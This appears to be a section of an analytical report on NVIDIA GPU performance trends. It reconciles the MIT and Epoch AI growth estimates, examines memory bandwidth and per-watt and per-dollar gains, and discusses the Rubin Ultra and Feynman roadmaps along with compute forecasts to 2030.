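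### Why MIT finds 62% and Epoch AI finds 36%

Del Sozzo and colleagues give two reasons why Epoch AI finds slower growth. Epoch's data cover about 170 devices, including AMD and Google chips and desktop graphics cards, some of which few AI developers use. Epoch also puts ordinary and Tensor Core arithmetic in separate series.

Four NVIDIA flagships are enough to show the effect of separating them. The table gives the peak dense FP16 performance of each in TFLOPS. The last column switches to Tensor Core figures once they are available, as the MIT study does. The bottom row gives the growth rate from a line fitted to each column.

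| GPU | Year | Without Tensor Cores | Tensor Cores only | Joined series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 21 | | 21 |
| V100 | 2017 | 31 | 125 | 125 |
| A100 | 2020 | 78 | 312 | 312 |
| H100 | 2022 | 130 | 989 | 989 |
| Annual growth | | 35% | 50% | 75% |

The joined series grows faster than either series it combines. It rises sixfold between 2016 and 2017, mostly because the V100's figure counts a different kind of unit, and the fitted line spreads that jump over the whole period.

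The choice of chips seems to matter less. Without Tensor Cores, these four GPUs improved by 35% a year, almost the same as Epoch's 36% for a much more varied group. Four chips are weak evidence, but the FP32 figures for the first and last GPUs in the MIT study are consistent with this. From the C870 to the B300 (Blackwell Ultra), the FP32 peak rose from 0.35 TFLOPS to 1,125 with Tensor Cores, or 57% a year. According to Epoch's data, Blackwell Ultra reaches only 80 TFLOPS without them, which lowers the rate to 35%.

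Del Sozzo and colleagues defend the joined series by arguing that both kinds of unit share limited space on the chip. NVIDIA can remove ordinary units to make room for Tensor Cores, and a series covering only ordinary units would then show a decline even if the chip had become more useful. As with FP64, a joined series suits buyers whose programs mostly multiply matrices.

Neither study separates formats completely. Epoch's table lists the H100 at 130 TFLOPS for ordinary FP16 and 990 on Tensor Cores, but it lists the B200 at 2,200 for both. The ordinary FP16 series therefore seems to include Tensor Core figures for some of the newest chips, which would make the 36% growth rate too high.

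The MIT study mixes number formats within a series. Its FP16 series uses FP32 figures for GPUs released before 2016, because those chips could not do 16-bit arithmetic faster than 32-bit. From 2020, its FP32 series uses TF32, a 19-bit Tensor Core format with the range of FP32 but the precision of FP16. The researchers object to mixing formats in Huang's law, but they do the same on a smaller scale when they count TF32 as FP32.

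### One jump between two steadier periods

The 62% rate does not describe any long period well. The next table divides the MIT study's 18 years at the M40 (the last flagship without fast FP16) and the V100 (the first with Tensor Cores).

| Period | GPUs | Peak FP16 or equivalent (TFLOPS) | Gain | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2015 | C870 to M40 | 0.35 to 6.84 | 20× | 45% |
| 2015–2017 | M40 to V100 | 6.84 to 125 | 18× | 327% |
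| 2017–2025 | V100 to B300 | 125 to 2,250 | 18× | 44% |

NVIDIA made as large a gain in the two years to 2017 as in the following eight. Growth was 44–45% a year both before and after that two-year jump. Including Rubin's 4,000 TFLOPS, growth from 2017 to 2026 is 47% a year, which fits this pace.

For projecting FP16 performance, the rate since 2017, 44% a year, is therefore a better starting point than 62%, unless NVIDIA is preparing another change as large as Tensor Cores. Over five years, 62% annual growth multiplies performance by 11, while 44% multiplies it by 6. Even the 44% rate includes the gain from putting two dies in a package. Performance per die grew 32% a year from the V100 to the B300.

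### The FP64 trend without the B300

In the MIT study, a GPU has many FP64 units if it has more than eight per SM. The B300 has too few, so the 41% trend for each year's best GPU ends with the B200, even though the B300 was the best GPU of 2025 by the study's own definition.

In a simple fit to eight flagships with many FP64 units (the C2050, K20X, K40, P100, V100, A100, H100 and B200), peak FP64 performance grew 41% a year, the same rate as in the MIT study. The fit uses Tensor Core figures where they are higher.

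| GPUs in the fit | Annual FP64 growth |
|---|---|
| Eight flagships, 2010–2024 | 41% |
| The same, plus the B300 | 23% |
| The same, plus Rubin but not the B300 | 34% |

Leaving out the B300 is reasonable when measuring how fast GPUs designed for science have improved. But it gives a misleading picture of how much FP64 performance NVIDIA's newest flagship offers, because the rule removes a chip from the trend when NVIDIA cuts its FP64 hardware. Rubin has enough FP64 units to qualify, so growth has slowed even under the MIT rule. The study does report the fall in FP64 performance since the H100.

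### Clock rates and prices

The MIT figures are all peaks at the boost clock, which a GPU cannot sustain. They overstate a chip's performance, but this has little effect on growth over a long period. If the newest GPUs could sustain only 80% of their boost clock while the oldest ran at their full listed speed, the correction would lower FP16 growth over 18 years from 62% to about 60% a year.

Errors in price have a larger effect. NVIDIA rarely announces an official price for its best GPUs, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues found launch prices for only 68 of the 102 GPUs, so their per-dollar figures omit a third of the dataset. If the missing GPUs were unusually cheap or expensive for their performance, those figures would be wrong even if every known price were correct.

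The researchers also acknowledge the limits of peak figures and plan a later study with benchmarks.

### Memory bandwidth

In the MIT data, memory bandwidth grew 23% a year across all GPUs and 30% for the best ones. Much of the gain came from HBM. The P100, the first NVIDIA GPU to use it, had more than twice the bandwidth of the fastest Maxwell card. Since then, bandwidth has grown 27% a year on GPUs with HBM. It has grown about 13% a year since 2007 on GPUs with GDDR, the cheaper memory common in graphics cards.

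Arithmetic improved faster than memory bandwidth, so programs have to do more operations with each byte to reach peak performance. Dense FP16 performance per unit of bandwidth rose 33% a year across all the GPUs. FP64 performance per unit of bandwidth rose 11% a year on GPUs with many FP64 units and did not rise on those with few.

*AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar gap over 20 years of server hardware. The table shows the growth every two years and the total gain over the period.

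| | Every two years | Over 20 years | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic | 3.0× | 60,000× | 73% |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6× | 100× | 26% |
| Links between chips | 1.4× | 30× | 18% |

Their growth rate for arithmetic is even higher than MIT's, partly because the series starts with the R10000, a conventional 1990s processor, and so includes the switch to GPUs. Their growth rate for memory is between MIT's two figures. The term "memory wall" in their title dates from 1995, when William Wulf and Sally McKee predicted that processors would eventually spend most of their time waiting for memory.

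The gap between 16-bit performance and memory bandwidth widened from the A100 to the B200, then narrowed with Rubin. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), 16-bit performance rose about sevenfold from the A100 to the B200, while bandwidth rose fourfold. Rubin's bandwidth is 2.75 times the B200's, but its FP16 peak is 1.8 times as high. A program needs 156 FP16 operations per byte to reach the peak on an A100, 281 on a B200 and 182 on Rubin. For FP4, the number rose from 1,125 on the B200 to 1,591 on Rubin.

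### Performance per watt and per dollar

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted trends to Epoch's data on data-center GPUs to forecast computing costs for *To Store or To Regenerate?*, which examines when generating an AI image again becomes cheaper than keeping it on a disk. The price per TFLOPS of dense FP16 fell 30% a year, and the energy per operation fell 31% a year. When they instead used each GPU's performance in the shortest number format its Tensor Cores support, the declines were 41% and 42%.

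A rate of cost decline has to be converted before it can be compared with a growth rate. If a given amount of performance costs 30% less after a year, a dollar buys 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43 times as much, which is growth of 43%.

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years for performance per watt, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gives growth of about 40% a year in 2026. The table shows all the estimates as annual growth rates.

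| Study | Performance counted | Growth per watt | Growth per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, 2019 | Peak at base clock | 19–26% | |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | FP32 | | 33% |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | FP32 | 26% | 39% |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Leading AI chips | 40% | |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | Dense FP16 | about 55% | 41% |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2026 | Dense FP16 | 45% | 43% |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2026 | Shortest format | 72% | 69% |

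In the MIT data, performance grew faster per watt than per dollar because prices rose faster than power limits. Growth per dollar was 2 to 3 percentage points lower for the best GPU of each year than for all GPUs, because NVIDIA charges more for its fastest chips.

An estimate that counts only ordinary arithmetic, leaving out Tensor Cores, is again lower. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite a study by the economist Martin Baily and others, which found that the price per TFLOPS fell 24% a year, so TFLOPS per dollar grew 32% a year. The study covered laptop and desktop GPUs as well as data-center ones.

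The two highest estimates of growth in FP16 performance per watt also include the jump to Tensor Cores. Zheng and colleagues' figures give 14.1 joules per trillion FP16 operations for the P100 and 0.44 for the B200. The V100, released with Tensor Cores a year after the P100, needed only 2.4 joules at its 300-watt limit. From the V100 to the B200, performance per watt therefore grew 27% a year, about half the MIT rate.

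Performance per dollar follows the same pattern. Zheng and colleagues put the V100 at $92 per TFLOPS of FP16 and the B200 at $16 in one place and $18 in another, which implies growth of 26–28% a year. The $18 figure assumes that a B200 costs $40,000. At $30,000, growth would be 32% a year, so uncertainty about one chip's price can shift the result by several percentage points.

### What buyers got for their money

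A fit to launch prices treats a GPU that sold a few thousand units like one that sold millions. Epoch AI avoided this in a study of 24 chips from NVIDIA and other companies by using estimates of how many of each buyers bought in every quarter from 2023 to 2025:

**performance per dollar = sum of (peak × bits per number × chips sold) ÷ sum of (price × chips sold)**

Multiplying speed by the number of bits removes most of the gain from shorter formats. The H100 does 989 trillion operations per second in FP16 and 1,979 trillion in FP8, and both work out to about 15,800 trillion bit-operations per second. By this measure, halving the number of bits counts as progress only if it more than doubles the speed. FP4 does this on Blackwell Ultra, where it is three times as fast as FP8.

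By this measure, performance per dollar grew 49% a year adjusted for inflation and 45% unadjusted. The 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66%. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still gave 49% as the current rate in November 2026. Epoch AI had earlier estimated 30% a year for leading AI chips, the figure Del Sozzo and colleagues used for comparison.

Here too, the estimated growth rate depends on the method. Performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold from the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025, or 40% a year when calculated from those two quarters alone. The fitted rate is higher because performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year.

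Most of that acceleration came from buyers switching to Blackwell. The table shows how the switch changed the average for two kinds of chip within one quarter. Performance per dollar is relative to an H100 at its 2025 price.

| | Performance per dollar, late 2024 | Spending (billions) | Performance per dollar, early 2025 | Spending (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 0.90 | $19.6 | 0.98 | $8.7 |
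| GB200 | 1.72 | $7.7 | 1.73 | $19.8 |
| Average, weighted by spending | 1.13 | | 1.50 | |

The spending-weighted average rose 33% in three months, although the GB200 hardly changed and the H100 became only slightly cheaper. A spending-weighted series therefore shows progress when new chips reach buyers in large numbers, which is later than in a series based on launch dates.

Comparing two individual chips over a longer period gives a similar rate. Epoch estimates that the GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, adjusted for inflation, and performs about 200 times as well. That makes it 37 times as cost-effective, which is also an improvement of 49% a year over nine years. Like the MIT series, however, this comparison starts just before Tensor Cores were introduced.

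Epoch keeps the price of most chips fixed over time, so it misses later discounts. It also values Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, while NVIDIA's prices include NVIDIA's profit. This is part of the reason Google's TPU v6e appears 2.5 times as cost-effective as the GB300. The effect on the average is limited because NVIDIA received most of the spending, but it would grow if buyers shifted toward Google's chips.

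By the end of 2025, the GB200 and GB300 made up 79% of the spending in Epoch's data, and the H100 and H200 only 1%. Buyers could gain little more by switching from Hopper to Blackwell, so further growth depended on lower prices and later chips.

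## Forecasts and announced GPUs for 2027 to 2030

NVIDIA plans to release Rubin Ultra in 2027 and a new architecture, Feynman, in 2028. It announced that Rubin Ultra would have twice Rubin's peak performance, entirely because it would use four dies instead of two, but according to later reports NVIDIA has gone back to two. It has not announced Feynman's peak performance.

New manufacturing processes and higher power limits could raise peak performance per package by roughly 50–60% a year until 2030. Performance per watt would grow by only about 17% a year unless NVIDIA also introduces shorter number formats or much more efficient designs.

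### NVIDIA's roadmap in December 2026

NVIDIA presented its current roadmap at a conference in March 2026. According to The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia*, Rubin Ultra was to have four compute dies and 1 TB of memory in one package. A new rack called Kyber would hold 144 of these packages, twice as many as the current rack, Oberon.

Reports of a smaller design soon followed. On April 1, TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) cited a Taiwanese newspaper's claim that factories were planning for two dies. By late June, SemiAnalysis was saying that NVIDIA had canceled the four-die version, according to Shilov's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (2026).

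The problem with the four-die Rubin Ultra seems to be mechanical. 龙 explains in *曝英伟达4芯片Rubin Ultra“发布仅三个月后就遭取消”引热议* that the base beneath the dies bent in several directions, so the dies did not make full contact with it. SemiAnalysis concluded that the new Rubin Ultra would have half the announced performance. Critics replied that the news was three months old and that the total number of dies had not changed. Wccftech expects NVIDIA to reach the announced performance by putting pairs of two-die packages on one board. This is compatible with SemiAnalysis's conclusion, which is about performance per package rather than per board.

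Rubin Ultra's rack and memory are also in doubt. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) cites SemiAnalysis's claim that problems with Kyber's central circuit board caused a delay, and that NVIDIA dropped a stopgap rack after customers objected. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* cited a report that some test versions had only 192 or 256 GB of the older HBM4 memory because NVIDIA feared a shortage.

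NVIDIA told Tom's Hardware that its roadmap was "intact" but did not say whether the Kyber delay was real. In November, Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said in NVIDIA's quarterly results that the roadmap was on track. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, reports that the roadmap still has Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028, with supply agreements through the end of the decade. The release years are therefore better supported than the specifications.

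| | Rubin | Rubin Ultra, as announced | Rubin Ultra, as later reported | Feynman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2026 | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
| Process | 3 nm | 3 nm | 3 nm | A16 (reported) |
| Compute dies per package | 2 | 4 | 2 | Stacked, number unknown |
| Memory | 288 GB | 1 TB | 192 or 256 GB in some tests | Custom HBM, size unknown |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 19.2 | 32 | Unknown | Unknown |
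| Sparse FP4 peak (PFLOPS) | 50 | 100 | About 50 | Not announced |
| Power (watts) | 1,800–2,300 | 3,600–4,600 (estimate) | 1,800–2,300 (estimate) | Unknown |

The power estimates assume that each die uses as much power as a Rubin die. They are consistent with the figure NVIDIA gave in 2025 of 600 kilowatts for a Kyber rack, which is about 4,200 watts per package, including the rack's CPUs and networking.

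Rubin's specifications changed late in its development. SemiAnalysis had listed 20.5 TB/s of memory bandwidth in 2025, and NVIDIA listed 22 TB/s in February 2026. Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026) found that NVIDIA had lowered the figure to 19.2 TB/s by September and cut the speed of the links between GPUs by 17%. In the eight-GPU server, memory bandwidth fell 26%, to about 16 TB/s per GPU. Amir's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026) reported that NVIDIA made the changes quietly. The FP4 peak stayed the same, so a forecast based on peak performance would not have reflected the cuts.

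### Growth implied by Rubin Ultra

NVIDIA's figure of 100 PFLOPS for Rubin Ultra is exactly twice Rubin's sparse peak. If the dense peak also doubles, it will be 70 PFLOPS with four dies and 35 with two. The table compares both Rubin Ultra configurations with Rubin and the faster version of the 2024 B200, which has a dense peak of 10 PFLOPS at 1,200 watts.

| Dense FP4 performance | Four dies | Two dies |
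|---|---|---|
| Change from Rubin, per package | +100% | None |
| Change from Rubin, per die | None | None |
| Change from Rubin, per watt | About none | About none |
| Annual growth from the B200, per package | 91% | 52% |
| Annual growth from the B200, per die | 52% | 52% |
| Annual growth from the B200, per watt | 22–33% | 22–33% |

Dropping two dies cuts annual growth per package from 91% to 52% but does not affect growth per die or per watt. Per-package growth will therefore be an unreliable measure of technical progress in 2027.

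Even the four-die version would have done less for programs limited by memory bandwidth. Its 32 TB/s would have been 1.67 times Rubin's bandwidth but shared among twice as many dies, so each die would have had 17% less than in Rubin. The Next Platform calculates that the memory could have run at 64 TB/s and suspects that NVIDIA slowed it to limit power and heat.

The reported memory cuts would matter more. A single GPU running the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples could hold 167 conversations of 8,000 tokens with Rubin's 288 GB, but only 93 with 192 GB.

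### What Feynman could add

Jensen Huang has confirmed that Feynman will stack GPU dies, according to heise online's *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM*. Jon Peddie Research says that TSMC will make it on its A16 process. TweakTown, citing the Taiwanese newspaper DigiTimes, also names A16 and expects mass production in the second half of 2028. The process is less certain than the stacking, because The Next Platform wrote that NVIDIA had confirmed only the stacking and the custom memory.

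A16 moves the wires that supply power to the back of the chip, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front. TSMC says it uses 15–20% less power than N2P, the improved 2 nm process, at the same speed. N2P uses 36% less than 3 nm. Moving from 3 nm directly to A16 would therefore reduce energy per operation to:

**0.64 × (0.80 to 0.85) = 51–54% of Rubin's**

This would improve efficiency about 1.9-fold in two years, or 38% a year. That is unusually fast for a change of process, but NVIDIA would be skipping a process generation after using 5 nm-class technology for several years. From the H100 in 2022 to Feynman in 2028, process improvements would raise efficiency by an average of about 18% a year.

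Density would improve much less. TSMC's figures imply that A16 fits about 1.3 times as many transistors into the same area as 3 nm, so most of any large gain in peak performance would have to come from more silicon. The Next Platform guesses that Feynman will have at least eight dies, each half the present maximum size, because it expects TSMC to use lithography machines that print a smaller area. TSMC has said that A16 does not need those machines. Eight half-size dies would have the same area as four current ones and, with 1.3 times the density, would reach about 91 PFLOPS of dense FP4 at Rubin's clock rate. That would be growth of 61% a year from Rubin, somewhat less than the doubling of earlier years. Later reports that NVIDIA could not package four dies make this guess less likely.

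### The remaining sources of improvement

NVIDIA can still improve its GPUs in several ways, but many of them raise peak performance without making each operation cheaper. The table gives rough limits for 2030, starting from Rubin.

| Source | Possible gain in peak | Possible gain per watt | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit numbers | 2× | About 2× | Accuracy |
| More sparsity | Unclear | Unclear | Retraining and irregular data |
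| More dies per package | 2× or more | Almost none | Warping and power |
| Stacked dies | Depends on how many | Some, from shorter wires | Heat |
| New processes (A16) | 1.9× at the same power | 1.9× | Cost |
| Higher power | 2.6–3.3× | None | Cooling and electricity |
| Specialized chips | Depends on the task | Depends on the task | Changes in AI models |

**Shorter formats.** Dally was asked in June 2026, in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, what would follow FP4. He said that upcoming GPUs would include things he could not discuss, and that formats could go "quite a bit less than four bits". One option he described is a symbol table, which lets the 16 possible 4-bit codes stand for any 16 values. Developers can then put most of those values where a network's weights are most common, instead of spacing them evenly. This saves memory and bandwidth, but the chip has to look up each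 value before multiplying it. The values may also need more than 4 bits, so storage formats could become shorter than the formats used for arithmetic.

**Sparsity.** Skipping zeros used to double NVIDIA's listed peak, but on Rubin it raises the FP4 peak by a factor of only 1.43, from 35 to 50 PFLOPS. Dally said developers can remove most of a network's connections without losing accuracy, but he spent years on hardware designs that failed to benefit from removing them. One of them, SCNN, multiplied only nonzero numbers but then had to send each product to a different place in memory, which took too much energy. A pattern with more zeros than 2:4 would need fewer multiplications but would make accuracy harder to preserve.

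**More dies.** TSMC is developing a way to assemble packages on large rectangular panels instead of round 300 mm wafers. The first panels measure about 310 by 310 mm, and later ones could have more than six times the area of a wafer. 龙 reports that TSMC plans mass production between late 2028 and mid-2029, too late for Rubin Ultra. Until then, NVIDIA can connect more packages on a board or in a rack, but the customer pays for the extra silicon and electricity.

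**Stacking.** Stacked dies can exchange data over much shorter distances. By Dally's rule of thumb, reading a number from a small memory next to the arithmetic units takes about 5 picojoules. Reading it from a large memory spread across the chip takes 50, of which 45 go to moving the address and the data. Reading it from off the chip takes about 500. Memory stacked above the arithmetic units could avoid some of that movement. It would also free area on the lower die, which is useful because on-chip memory has almost stopped shrinking.

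Stacking two compute dies is harder. Rubin already uses 1.0–1.3 watts per square millimeter of compute die, including power for its memory. A second compute die on top would roughly double the heat from the same area unless both ran more slowly.

From the H100 to Rubin, the power limit rose 27–35% a year. At that pace, a 2030 GPU would use about 4,600–7,600 watts. A 100-megawatt data center that can power 40,000 Rubin GPUs could power only 12,000 to 16,000 of these. Higher power per GPU therefore helps when space or the number of packages is the limit, but not when electricity is.

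**Specialized chips.** Prefill needs mostly arithmetic and decoding needs mostly memory bandwidth, so NVIDIA could use different chips for each. In 2025 it announced Rubin CPX for prefill. SemiAnalysis lists CPX at 20 PFLOPS of dense FP4, 60% of what it then listed for Rubin. CPX uses cheaper memory, with only 2 TB/s of bandwidth. To reach its peak, it would have needed to perform 10,000 operations per byte read from memory. With NVFP4 weights, that means processing about 2,800 tokens at once, which is realistic for long prompts but not for decoding.

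CPX is missing from the 2026 roadmap. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026) suggests that NVIDIA now prefers the chips it obtained in a $20 billion deal with Groq, a company that makes inference hardware. These chips keep a model's weights in on-chip memory. The Next Platform's figures allow a comparison of one rack of each kind:

| | 72 Rubin GPUs | 256 Groq chips |
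|---|---|---|
| FP8 peak (PFLOPS) | 1,260 | 315 |
| Memory (GB) | 20,700 | 128 |
| Memory bandwidth (PB/s) | 1.4 | 40 |

The Groq rack has 29 times the bandwidth but less than a hundredth of the memory. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need 22 such racks just to hold its weights in FP8. The next Groq chip, which NVIDIA plans for 2027, supports NVFP4, which could roughly halve that number. Dally, who counts fast decoding among his priorities, said that Blackwell reaches about 250 tokens per second per user and that NVIDIA wants to reach 2,500 or 5,000.

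Dally also warned against specializing too far. For example, a chip built around the usual form of attention might have run DeepSeek-V3 badly, because that model handles attention differently. He estimated that designing a new GPU takes about 3,000 person-years, so NVIDIA cannot quickly replace a chip that suits only older models. His long-term idea is a GPU with blocks of circuitry that software can reconfigure for each task.

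New processes and higher power can be combined into a rough forecast. More dies are not a separate factor here, because they are one of the ways to use the additional power:

**1.9 × (2.6 to 3.3) = 4.9 to 6.3 times Rubin's peak in 2030**

This is 49–58% growth a year per package. A 2-bit format that doubled peak performance would raise annual growth to 77–88%, still below doubling every year. Performance per watt would grow 17% a year without the new format and 40% with it. These estimates leave out improvements in circuit design and data movement, which could be large, since Dally considers a tenfold gain in efficiency possible overall. They also assume that a GPU can use more power every year and that a 2-bit format works well, neither of which is certain.

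### The argument that GPUs have little left to gain

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who works on low-precision neural networks, argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) that GPU performance per dollar had peaked in about 2018. He attributed later gains to features that designers could add only once, including Tensor Cores, high-bandwidth memory and the 8-bit and 4-bit formats. He thought these were now used up, and that further changes would mostly trade memory use against speed.

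Del Sozzo and colleagues also call it implausible that number formats could keep getting shorter, and describe specialization as a route to better performance "at least temporarily". They point out that GPU improvements have come with higher prices and power consumption, unlike those of conventional processors in the years of Dennard scaling.

Dettmers's list of one-time features matches the record well, but his conclusion is too strong. Dense FP16 performance per dollar grew 26–28% a year from the V100 to the B200, without further gains from Tensor Cores or a shorter format. Rubin, released after his essay, uses the same format and number of dies as the faster B200 but has 3.5 times its dense FP4 peak. FP4 performance per watt improved by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3.

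Other figures support him. FP16 performance per watt hardly changed between those two chips, and NVIDIA got part of the FP4 gain by favoring short formats. His argument therefore supports a forecast of slower growth better than a claim that growth has ended.

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, replied in *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (December 2025) that AI developers use existing chips poorly. Recent training runs had reached only about 20% of peak performance, and the available models had mostly been trained on older hardware. If better software raised that figure to 40%, it would double the work done by the same GPUs. This is a good reason to expect more computing for AI, but it doesn't address Dettmers's claim about the chips themselves.

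Dally seems to expect slower growth than annual doubling. When a member of the audience doubted that computing for AI could grow another 10 million-fold in ten years, he answered that NVIDIA would get there by "doubling our performance every GPU generation". New architectures arrive about every two years, so this would mean growth of about 41% a year, close to the 35% that he and his colleagues forecast in 2021. Performance would then rise only 32-fold in ten years, and the remaining factor of about 300,000 would have to come from using more GPUs, running them for longer or using them better. If by "generation" he meant NVIDIA's yearly product updates, performance would rise 1,024-fold, leaving a factor of about 10,000.

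### What AI forecasters assume

Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), written for the AI 2027 scenario, assumed that chips would improve by 35% a year and that production would grow by 65% a year. Together these would multiply the world's AI computing power by about 2.25 each year, or tenfold from March 2025 to December 2027.

The assumption about chips fits some measures and not others:

| Measure | Annual growth |
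|---|---|
| Dean's assumption | 35% |
| Dense FP16 per GPU, B200 to Rubin | 33% |
| Dense FP16 per die, A100 to Rubin | 36% |
| Dense FP16 per GPU, H100 to Rubin | 42% |
| Dense FP8 per GPU, H100 to Rubin | 72% |

For FP16, 35% is a good estimate. It is too low for developers who have switched to FP8, and much too low for agents if Epoch AI's estimated 25-fold gain from the H100 to the GB300 is right. Total growth has also been faster than Dean assumed. Epoch found that 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year.

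To estimate how much electricity the largest training runs would use, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) assumed that energy efficiency would keep improving at its historical rate of 28% a year, making hardware about four times as efficient by 2030. It counted the switch to FP8 separately, as another factor of two. From the H100 to Rubin, dense performance per watt grew 28–36% a year in FP8 but only 5–12% in FP16. Epoch's assumption has therefore held so far for training in FP8, but it would be too optimistic for a developer who still needs 16-bit arithmetic.

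### Three growth rates compounded to 2030

The next table starts from Rubin's dense FP4 peak of 35 PFLOPS and applies each of three growth rates for four years. The last two columns also assume that the number of GPUs in use grows 65% a year, Dean's rate for chip production. Shares are calculated using logarithms, as before.

| Annual growth per GPU | Gain per GPU | Peak in 2030 (PFLOPS) | GPUs needed to match 100,000 Rubins | Growth in total computing power | Share from more GPUs |
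|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 3.3× | 116 | 30,000 | 25× | 63% |
| 60% | 6.6× | 229 | 15,000 | 49× | 52% |
| 100% | 16× | 560 | 6,250 | 119× | 42% |

If performance grew 100% a year rather than 35%, it would be almost five times as high by 2030. A company could make up for the slower rate by buying five times as many GPUs, but that would cost more and take more space and electricity.

Much of the growth in computing for AI has long come from buying more GPUs. Dally said that the computing power needed to train a leading model rose 10 million-fold from 2012 to about 2024. He attributed a factor of 5,000 to better GPUs and 2,000 to using more of them, so the increase in number accounts for 47% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. But his 5,000 includes FP4 and sparsity, which developers did not use to train the leading models of 2024. The H100's dense FP16 peak is about 250 times the K20X's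 FP32 peak. On that basis, better GPUs account for about a third of the growth, and the rest came from more GPUs, longer training runs and better use of the hardware.

Recent spending suggests a similar division. NVIDIA's data-center revenue grew 110% in the year to October 2026, and Kerravala reports that the company expects total revenue to grow about 75% in its next fiscal year. If performance per dollar keeps improving at Epoch AI's estimated rate of 49% a year, 75% more spending would buy 2.6 times as much computing power. Higher spending would account for 58% of that growth, and better or cheaper chips for 42%.
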